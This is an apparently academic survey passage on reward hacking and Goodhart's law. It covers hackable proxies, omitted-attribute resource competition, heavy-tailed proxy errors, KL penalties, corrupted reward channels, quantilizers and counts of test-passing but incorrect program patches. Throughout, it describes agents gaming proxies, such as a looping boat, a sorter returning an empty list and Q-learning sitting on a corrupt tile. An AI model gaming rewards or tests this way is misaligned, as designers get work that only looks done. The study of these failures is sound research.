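A finite set of policies has gaps, so the step that creates a misranked pair may not be possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their original statement, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Under this condition, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

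The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Every strict ranking reverses along the way, and two policies must tie before they swap places. Stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently, but reverses no ranking. The missing condition matters because policies on a single line all tie at the same moment. For example, suppose three policies clean a single room never, half the time and always. Any reward ranks them in that order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no proxy can tie two of them without tying all three.

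The theorem applies to the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, but it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. That proxy may be hard to find or very close to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings of those policies. For each of these 12, a proxy can tie only one pair of policies at a time without making all four equal, and only two of the six pairs can be tied this way.

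### Counting the cleaning robot's policies

None of these theorems shows that exploits are in the majority, since a single misranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable. The proxy that pays only for the attic shows how little this can mean. The last column subtracts 0.1 from the proxy for each room cleaned, as a cost of effort:

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Attic proxy | Attic proxy minus effort |
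|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |

Eight policies form 28 pairs. Without the effort cost, the attic proxy misorders only one pair, ranking cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Four policies tie for the best proxy score, and one of them cleans every room. If the owner insists on three clean rooms, the other three are exploits, but if two clean rooms are enough, only the policy that cleans the attic alone is. The four top scorers average 2 clean rooms, compared with 1.5 for all eight policies, so picking a top scorer at random is better on average than picking any policy at random.

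If a policy chooses which of a house's n rooms to clean, and a proxy rewards cleaning k of them, then 2^(n−k) policies tie for the best score and only one of them cleans every room. With ten rooms and one rewarded room, 512 policies tie. They clean 5.5 rooms on average, compared with 5 across all policies. Each room that the proxy omits doubles the number of tied policies, but each omitted room is still clean in half of them.

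An unhackable proxy can have just as many ties. Suppose the attic is worth 1 to the owner and the other nine rooms are worth 0.1 each. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is unhackable over the deterministic policies, because the other rooms together are worth less than the attic. Yet 511 of the 512 top scorers leave at least one room dirty. The harm is limited, since even the worst of them gives the owner 1 out of a possible 1.9. A proxy can therefore be unhackable and still have mostly unintended solutions among its top scorers, or be hackable and have few.

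The effort cost breaks the four-way tie in favor of cleaning only the attic. This earns a true reward of 1, less than the average of 1.5 for a policy picked at random. In general, any cost per room between 0 and 1 makes it best to clean exactly the k paid rooms, which earns less true reward than a random policy does on average whenever k is less than half of n. A small bonus for each clean room would instead break the tie in favor of cleaning the whole house. In both cases, three of the four tied policies leave at least one room dirty, so their majority can't be used to predict which policy a maximizer will choose. A search that picked among the four at random would choose one of those three with probability 3/4.

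Skalse and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." Their definition also includes pairs of policies that no search is likely to find. A robot that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, but nobody expects training to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work could count misordered policies, which would require assumptions about how likely optimization is to encounter each one. A base distribution supplies the same information for a search that samples and filters.

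### Omitted features that compete for resources

In the cleaning example, the designer has to add the penalty for effort by hand. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model in which limited resources have the same effect. The designer cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. If optimization of the proxy settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards.

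Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. Shifting resources toward the first two attributes first raises utility, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy keeps rising until the levels are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, by which point utility has fallen to 14.1.

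That is a loss but not a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that utility can fall below any level one cares to name, and this result needs two conditions:

- Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Steadily diminishing returns that shrink toward zero are enough, if utility and resource costs are both sums over the separate attributes and the cost of raising an attribute never becomes negligible.
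- At least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough.

A small example shows how much the second condition matters. A measured attribute and an unmeasured one have levels that add up to at most 10, and each contributes 1 − 2^(−level) to utility. An even split gives a utility of about 1.94. If neither level can drop below 0, an agent that maximizes the measured attribute ends at 10 and 0, with a utility of about 1. If the unmeasured level can drop to −10, the agent ends at 20 and −10, with a utility of about −1,022. The proxy omits the same attribute in both cases, so the difference comes from how far the environment lets that attribute fall.

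The loss occurs with any algorithm that pushes the proxy to its limit, even if only one state lies there, so it does not depend on the number of bad states. It also requires the proxy to stay fixed. If the agent holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, and the proxy values the rest as the designer does, each gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility.

A designer can also change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility will rise, even though each proxy is incomplete, if the proxy always covers the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource and the designer updates it before the world changes much. This guarantee assumes that the agent wastes nothing. If the agent might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, no benefit is guaranteed, and the safest choice is to switch it off at once.

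### Gaming as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an older result from economics, that workers shift their effort toward the tasks an employer can measure. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real objective, drives the agent's behavior. If the designer gives a dimension weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts on these weights:

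checked dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unchecked dimension: (1 − λ)w

Wang and Huang prove that, when effort has diminishing returns, an agent generally puts less effort into unchecked dimensions than the designer would choose. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that engineers can fix.

The distortion at equilibrium can be very small. Suppose quality has two equally important dimensions, only one of which the evaluation checks, with r and w both 1 and quality in each dimension equal to the square root of effort. If λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the checked dimension instead of half, and total quality is 5 percent below the best possible. If λ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.1 percent. Both cases count as reward hacking in this model, though neither closely resembles an agent flipping a Lego block to avoid stacking it.

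Wang and Huang make a stronger claim about agents that use tools. They assume that every tool adds a dimension of quality and every interacting pair of tools adds another. With T tools and a fraction α of pairs interacting, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions. Connecting a new tool takes a roughly fixed amount of work, but testing it with all the existing tools takes more work as their number grows. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions it covers falls toward zero.

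This result holds in the limit, which may be a long way off. Suppose the budget allows ten checks per tool and the number of dimensions is exactly the minimum in the formula. The checks can then cover every dimension for up to 19 tools if every pair of tools interacts, or up to 181 tools if one pair in ten does.

Each dimension also probably doesn't need its own check, because a single end-to-end test can detect failures in many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But the designer's true objective in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all N dimensions. An agent rewarded with that number would divide its effort perfectly, even though K would be 1. The number of scores therefore does not determine how much an evaluation covers. In the sorting example, two conditions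 were enough to define a correct answer for a list of any length.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how an analyst divides up quality. Splitting one unchecked dimension into ten lowers the measured coverage without changing anything the agent does. They also accept that effort on a checked dimension can improve an unchecked one, which reduces the distortion. If quality on most pairs of tools mainly reflects a few general skills, the number of dimensions that can go wrong independently could grow much more slowly than the number of pairs.

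Even if coverage falls toward zero, the harm does not necessarily grow. Wang and Huang's first result shows only that there is some distortion, but they infer from it that the harm grows. In the table below, all dimensions are equally important, λ is 0.5 and quality is again the square root of effort. In the middle column, each checked dimension has a reward weight of 1. In the last column, the checked dimensions share a total reward weight of N, so each one counts for more as their number falls.

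| Share of dimensions checked | Quality lost, weight of 1 each | Quality lost, fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the middle column, the agent puts four times as much effort into a checked dimension as into an unchecked one, but eventually there are so few checked dimensions that this makes little difference. The model's assumptions allow either column. Wang and Huang propose that future work give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure its quality on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out, which could help settle the matter.

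### How far apart the two rewards are

The theorem for stochastic policies implies that most of the random proxies Karwowski and colleagues tested are hackable, yet true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent of their experiments. The environments included grids, grids with a cliff along one edge, random networks, and trees. They applied 27 levels of optimization pressure using two methods. One rewarded the agent for acting randomly and gradually reduced that reward, and the other made actions with higher expected proxy reward increasingly likely.

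They explain the drops in true reward using the same visit counts, which for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Each reward is an arrow that points in the direction of its steepest increase. The angle between the two arrows, measured within the space that the shape occupies, is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, a search that starts inside the shape and follows the proxy's arrow will at first raise the true reward too. When the search reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and the true reward may begin to fall. It can fall only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and a line perpendicular to the face. Further optimization leads to more faces, and the true reward may start to fall at each change of direction.

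The angle also gives a rough estimate of how many pairs a proxy misranks. If the differences between policies pointed in every direction equally often, two rewards θ degrees apart would rank θ/180 of all pairs in opposite order. This is 0.6 percent of pairs at 1 degree and 25 percent at 45 degrees. Both proxies are hackable, even though they would misrank only a minority of pairs.

In further experiments, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward tended to drop more when the angle was larger, but the correlation was only 0.29, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of states had no significant effect. With two actions, an environment with 8 states has 256 deterministic policies and one with 64 states has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, yet the average drop stayed near 3 percent of the gap between the worst and best policies. Drops were very slightly smaller in environments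 with more actions. This is evidence against the idea that a larger number of possible behaviors by itself makes gaming worse. It is weaker evidence about the proportion of bad policies, because a larger environment has more good policies as well as more bad ones.

A designer who knows an upper limit on the angle can use it to decide when to stop optimizing. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that stops once the proxy gains too little per unit of change in the visit counts. The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

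Even a small difference between two rewards can be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate stage as well as a large reward for the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but is possible only once every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 per step for waiting at the intermediate stage, waiting yields about five times as much reward as pursuing the goal, and an agent that maximizes the proxy never reaches the goal. The boat in CoastRunners was in a similar position, with targets as the intermediate stage and finishing the course as the goal.

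## Theorems on how many top-scoring behaviors serve the true goal

A proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, so we can't infer from hackability how good the top scorers are as a group. A simple model treats each behavior's proxy score as its true value plus an error. If a search draws behaviors at random from its base distribution, the true value and the error both vary, and a high score can come from either.

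Suppose true value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Because their distributions are the same, each contributes half of any score on average, so behaviors that score t have an average true value of t/2. Raising the score therefore always raises the average true value, by half as much. Behaviors with below-average true value also become rarer as the score rises, from about 8 percent of behaviors that score 2 to 0.2 percent of those that score 4.

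The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In the last column below, the true value is still standard normal, but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails.

| Proxy score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
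|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

About one behavior in 900 scores 10 or more with the heavy-tailed error, compared with about one in a trillion with the normal error. A true value near 10 is almost impossible in both cases, so a behavior that scores 10 under the heavy-tailed error is nearly always an ordinary behavior with a huge error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of behaviors above a cutoff returns to the average of all behaviors as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average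 rises without limit. A comment under the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that "catastrophic" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another. Here it means that optimization loses everything it had gained, though the designer ends up no worse off than with a random choice.

In the heavy-tailed limit, a high proxy score gives no information about true value, so the top scorers have the same mix of true values as behaviors in general. If one behavior in a thousand does the intended task, then about one top scorer in a thousand does too. The majority claim is therefore true in this limit if most behaviors fail to do the intended task, and false if most of them do it.

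For some proxies between these cases, further selection eventually stops raising true value but does not lower it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out an example in which true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. Past a certain cutoff, the average true value stays constant, which by their formula is at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and at 0.58 if the average error is 1. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, and use "strong" for cases in which further selection lowers true value, as in the last column of the table. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the label "benign" for cases in which optimization remains useful.

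A high correlation between proxy and true value offers little protection when errors have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that in that case, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 may be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14 percent of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

These results concern scores that can keep rising. A pass-or-fail test suite has no tail, so the outcome depends on how often each kind of candidate passes.

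### Why a penalty for unusual behavior may not help

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models trained on human feedback. Developers usually penalize such a model for moving too far from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the model's outputs.

Heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. Suppose one output in a billion has an error above 1,000, and a new policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand but otherwise behaves like the original. The average score rises by about 1 or more, while the average true value hardly changes. The new policy's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.013 (with natural logarithms). If errors were standard normal, raising the average error by 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

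Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in real proxies, using two open reward models, which are neural networks that score text by how much people are likely to approve of it. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 replies from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards, on text that the chat model would almost never write. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Also, light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

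If errors were also independent of true value, these reward models should be safe to optimize. But earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality eventually falls as optimization of a reward model increases. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Kwa and colleagues show with a small example that light tails are not enough without independence. True value is standard normal. Behaviors with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of true value, yet the average true value of top scorers stays bounded however high the cutoff goes. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out to 1, because a higher true value still makes a high score likelier within the noisy range.)

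The result is much worse if the noise affects bad behaviors instead. Suppose only behaviors with a true value between −2 and −1 have this error. They make up 14 percent of all behaviors and 22 percent of those that score 2 or more, but 94 percent of those that score 4 or more. Bad behaviors can therefore go from a small minority to a large majority as the cutoff rises, even without a heavy tail, if the proxy measures them least accurately.

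*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence between true value and error more systematically. In one of its cases, true value is never negative and averages 1, and low-value behaviors tend to have larger errors. For one choice of parameters, behaviors that score above a high cutoff m have an average true value of roughly 1/m², so those that score above 10 are worth about 0.01 on average. With independent heavy-tailed errors, that average would have stayed near 1. A lighter-tailed error also makes true value fall faster in this case, which reverses the usual rule about tails.

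Dependence does less damage when true value and error are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that true value then keeps rising with the score as long as it varies more than the error does. Otherwise, true value can fall as the score rises. For example, if true value has variance 1, error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, their formula implies that behaviors with a high score t have an average true value of about −t/4. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with true value even among ordinary behaviors, so a designer who checked a random sample could notice the problem before optimizing.

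In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst behaviors. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the top scorers falls without limit. Whether optimization helps or harms therefore depends on whether the true value or the error has the heavier tail, and on which behaviors have the largest errors. Ordinary samples reveal little about either because they contain few extreme scores.

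### A few corrupt states among many good ones

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses a model with a finite number of states, such as locations in a house. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward. The agent sees only the observed reward, which equals the true reward except in *corrupt* states. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reading. *Regret* is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent that knows the environment would get.

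If the observed rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in the worst case. For every environment, there is another with the same observed rewards in which the good states are bad and the bad ones good. An agent can't tell the two apart, so its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues then consider a much easier problem. The agent can reach every state and stay there, at most two states are corrupt, and high true rewards are common (for example, at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more). Even so, with 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximizes observed reward has a worst-case regret of 0.99 per step, nearly the maximum. This happens when the state with the highest observed reward has the lowest true reward, and the state that looks worst is really the best. An agent that treats rewards only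 as evidence about true value does equally badly, because it cannot check which states are corrupt.

Choosing at random among high-reward states is much safer than maximizing observed reward. Suppose 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and 4 of them are corrupt with a true reward of 0. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there lands in a corrupt state 4 percent of the time, and its expected true reward is at least 0.96 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A maximizer always picks the state with the highest observed reward, so if that state is corrupt, the maximizer gets a true reward of 0.

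In this example, 96 percent of the high-scoring states are genuine, so the majority claim is false, but the maximizer always games the reward. It would do the same if only one state in a million were corrupt, provided it could find that state and no other scored higher. Strong optimization can therefore produce specification gaming even when exploits are very rare. If a strong maximizer repeatedly games its reward, that is evidence that an exploit exists and scores highest, but hardly any evidence that exploits are common.

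Which states are corrupt matters as much as how many. If corruption were equally likely to affect any of the 100 states, including the top one, the maximizer would also err 4 percent of the time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that choosing at random would then gain nothing. But an error that inflates a state's reward also makes that state more likely to rank first, and in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers.

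Raising the cutoff can turn a small minority of corrupt states into a majority. Suppose an environment has 100 states in total, with observed rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 4 of the states are corrupt. In the worst case, all four have observed rewards near 1 and true rewards of 0:

| Minimum observed reward | States that qualify | Corrupt share, worst case | True reward guaranteed to a random choice |
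|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 8% | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40% | 0.54 |
| 0.96 | 4 | 100% | 0 |

The guarantee in the last column is the cutoff multiplied by the share of genuine states. It is highest at an intermediate cutoff of 0.8, which agrees with Everitt and colleagues' general formula.

They also tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one corrupt tile, whose observed reward was 1 and true reward 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns to maximize reward, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The ranges in the last column cover three different cutoffs for the random choice:

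| Goal tiles | Corrupt share of high-reward tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 1 in 5 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

An even choice among the high-scoring behaviors would score 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The results are close to these values with two and four tiles but lower with one. Making exploits rarer helped the agent that chose at random but had no effect on Q-learning. The search claim therefore describes the random agent fairly well but fails for Q-learning, although both had the same high-scoring set.

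### Quantilizers and the choice of what to sample

Everitt and colleagues took the idea of random choice from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who called agents that use it quantilizers. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that takes a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action.

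MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, gives her main guarantee that the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of using the base distribution. This is because discarding 90 percent of the distribution makes any remaining action at most 10 times as likely. If people cause a certain kind of accident once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer that imitates them causes it at most once in 10,000, even if nobody thought to include the accident in the utility function. Best-of-n selection has a similar limit, since n draws can make an output at most n times as likely. In Wahi's example, 100 draws made the rare exploit about 79 times as likely.

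The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends using human behavior as the base, arguing that teachers may forget to penalize some failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the guarantee because the factors multiply. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so ten separate choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

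Sampling policies instead of states can also undo the protection. Everitt and colleagues point out that if there are many ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, many different policies would score highly by visiting it. Exploits would then be a large majority of the high-scoring policies even though corrupt states are rare, and picking one of these policies at random would be no safer than maximizing. The researchers propose sampling among policies that get their rewards from different states, but their general method requires estimating the value of every policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

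They also speculate that in CoastRunners, a quantilizer might need to give up only about 20 percent of the looping boat's score to choose among many ways of winning. That would work if winning policies greatly outnumber loops at the lower cutoff, which nobody has measured.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues examine a very strong maximizer in a world where bad outcomes are common. In their model, a designer's true reward function r* gives each possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives a fixed proxy r̂, learns how its environment works, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

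They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average true reward that a policy can earn without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, would fall over and lie there.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average true reward that comes from maximizing a reward function unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce those images.

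Marklund and colleagues consider situations in which V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between the two and is at least V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward from maximizing the unrelated function. Catastrophic performance in this sense is usually far better than what an agent would achieve by deliberately minimizing the true reward.

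Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / sup p_att) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, which is the number of bits r̂ contains about r*. Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p, so the KL term measures how different two coins are. An outcome's *attainability*, p_att, is the probability that an agent succeeds in producing that outcome when it knows its environment and tries to do so, averaged over the environments it might face. "Sup" picks out the most attainable outcome.

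A toy case shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is safe with a small probability p_safe and attainable with probability p_att, all independently. One can picture the outcomes as divided at random into 1/p_att groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which group that is, so in a large share of the groups, the outcome the proxy ranks highest needs to be safe. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so each group needs its own few bits, and the total is those bits times the number of groups.

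Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. The KL term is then

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 3.98 bits

and the whole bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is not much data by modern standards. But a person who chooses between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the same information would take at least 4 million such choices. If each took ten seconds, and a working year had 2,000 hours, the requirement would grow as follows:

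| Highest attainability | Minimum information | Minimum human labor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 megabytes | 5.5 working years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 gigabytes | 5,500 working years |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5 terabytes | 5.5 million working years |

A large company could collect enough human comparisons for the first row, and perhaps for the second with thousands of workers. Collecting enough for the third is infeasible, though a designer might get some of the information from existing text or other records. The attainability factor causes nearly all of the growth from row to row. Making the primordial baseline a thousand times smaller only raises the KL term from about 4 bits to 9.

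Marklund and colleagues expect a much larger requirement for the coding agent that maintains an energy grid. They estimate that specifying one outcome, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But their bound depends on the information needed to identify *some* safe outcome, which can be far less. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits can pick out a safe one from a random list, however long its full description is.

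The theorem also assumes that most outcomes are bad. If maximizing an unrelated reward usually led to acceptable results, V̄ would be close to V₀, the KL term would be close to zero, and the bound would place almost no requirement on the proxy. The grid example makes a low V̄ plausible for very capable agents, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it. The theorem therefore covers a different danger from the one a few corrupt states pose to a maximizer.

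### Whether information about one outcome helps with another

The result depends most on the assumption that true rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this assumption, learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about whether a blackout that starts a minute later is also bad. The requirement could be much lower if a proxy can generalize from one outcome to others, but not every kind of generalization lowers it.

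Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and offer a second theorem, which groups outcomes into clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same true reward, while rewards in different clusters are independent. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of clusters instead of single outcomes. They then argue that clusters may be just as hard to attain as single outcomes. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, a cluster has the same attainability as each of its members, and a factor of millions or billions would remain.

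This answer replaces one strong assumption with another. Suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the chance that at least one is attainable is also one in a million, and the bound is still 4 million bits. If they are attainable independently, that chance rises to 63 percent, and the bound falls to about 6 bits. Real clusters presumably lie between these two cases.

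The bound also depends on the most attainable cluster, so one cluster that is easy to reach is enough to make it small. "The grid keeps running as it does now" might be such a cluster, since Marklund and colleagues observe that the utility keeps its current value if the agent does nothing. For the bound to stay large, the designer's values must divide even such outcomes into a great many clusters that are hard to reach and have unrelated rewards.

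Clusters also don't capture similarity between one cluster and the next. A reward model that has learned to penalize blackouts might well penalize floods too, if both harm people. Marklund and colleagues leave this kind of generalization to future work. How well a learned proxy generalizes is partly an empirical question about neural networks, which the theorem cannot settle. The theorem does show that a designer who relies on a fixed proxy for a very strong maximizer also relies on that generalization, because listing the safe outcomes one by one would take too long.

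### Limited optimization

A weaker agent can do better with the same proxy. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from them. A parameter λ sets the optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the agent stays at the contemporary value V₀. As λ grows without limit, the agent becomes a pure maximizer, which leads to catastrophe if its proxy contains too little information.

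They prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an average true reward above V₀. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because a moderate amount of optimization is better than none or too much.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. A little optimization pressure shifts probability toward policies that score slightly above average. The noise averages out but the small true component does not, so true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies vary in true value. With more pressure, the agent can seek out the particular outcomes where the noise is high.

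The theorem guarantees only that a suitable λ exists. The improvement could be tiny, and a designer who cannot observe the true reward may not know when to stop. The proof also uses normally distributed noise, the most favorable case in the analysis of tails. Kwa and colleagues' result suggests that if the proxy's errors were heavy-tailed, a KL penalty could allow a very high proxy reward with almost no gain in true value.

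Both theorems about information also assume that the designer sets the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead ask about uncertain outcomes as it meets them and use the answers to update its proxy. In the toy case, the designer would then need to give information only about the group of outcomes that turned out to be attainable, which would take a few bits instead of 4 million.

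## Counting the software patches that pass a test suite

Theorems can show which mixes of good and bad top scorers are possible, but finding the actual mix requires counting. Researchers have done this in automatic program repair. A repair system such as GenProg starts with a faulty program and a test suite containing at least one test the program fails. It generates candidate patches, small edits to the code, and looks for one that passes every test. GenProg once "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. Passing the test suite is the proxy objective, and a working fix is the true objective. Since the system can list its candidates, people can check them one by one.

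A patch is *plausible* if it passes all the tests and *correct* if it also removes the defect without adding a new one. The plausible patches are the high-scoring set, and the incorrect ones among them are exploits.

Mechtaev, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Partitioning Patches into Test-equivalence Classes for Scaling Program Repair*, give a small example. A program should count the odd numbers from 1 to i, but it uses the wrong condition to decide which numbers to count. The only test sets i to 4 and expects the answer 2. Three of the five candidate conditions pass:

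- "The number is odd" counts 1 and 3, and is correct.
- "The number is even" counts 2 and 4.
- "The number is greater than 2" counts 3 and 4.

Exploits outnumber the correct patch two to one, though a second test with i = 3 would eliminate both exploits. A system with only the first test could still return the correct patch if it tried that patch before the exploits. But a system that considers only conditions that stay true for a while and then become false as the program counts down from 4 would return "greater than 2".

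### Correct and plausible patches for 69 defects

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, studied 69 real defects in eight open-source programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. The defects came from a benchmark that GenProg's developers had assembled. The candidate patches came from SPR and Prophet, two systems that Long and Rinard had built earlier. Both systems use the same few types of edit, such as tightening the condition of an if statement, making a statement conditional, or replacing one variable with another, but they try the candidates in different orders.

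In the basic search space, the systems edit the 200 statements that seem most likely to be at fault. Long and Rinard varied this number from 100 to 2,000 and switched two extra kinds of edit on and off. This gave 16 search spaces for each of the 69 defects, or 1,104 in all. For 45 defects, no space contained a correct patch. For the other 24, Long and Rinard ran both systems on all 16 spaces, which took 768 runs of up to 12 hours each, and judged the patches that passed.

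No defect had more than four correct patches in any search space, and most had at most one. There were typically hundreds to a thousand plausible patches for each correct one, except in php, where there were only tens. Long and Rinard say that correct patches were easy to tell from incorrect ones, because every correct patch was small and matched the developers' fix. Surprising but valid solutions, which make other high-scoring sets hard to classify, were therefore not a problem here.

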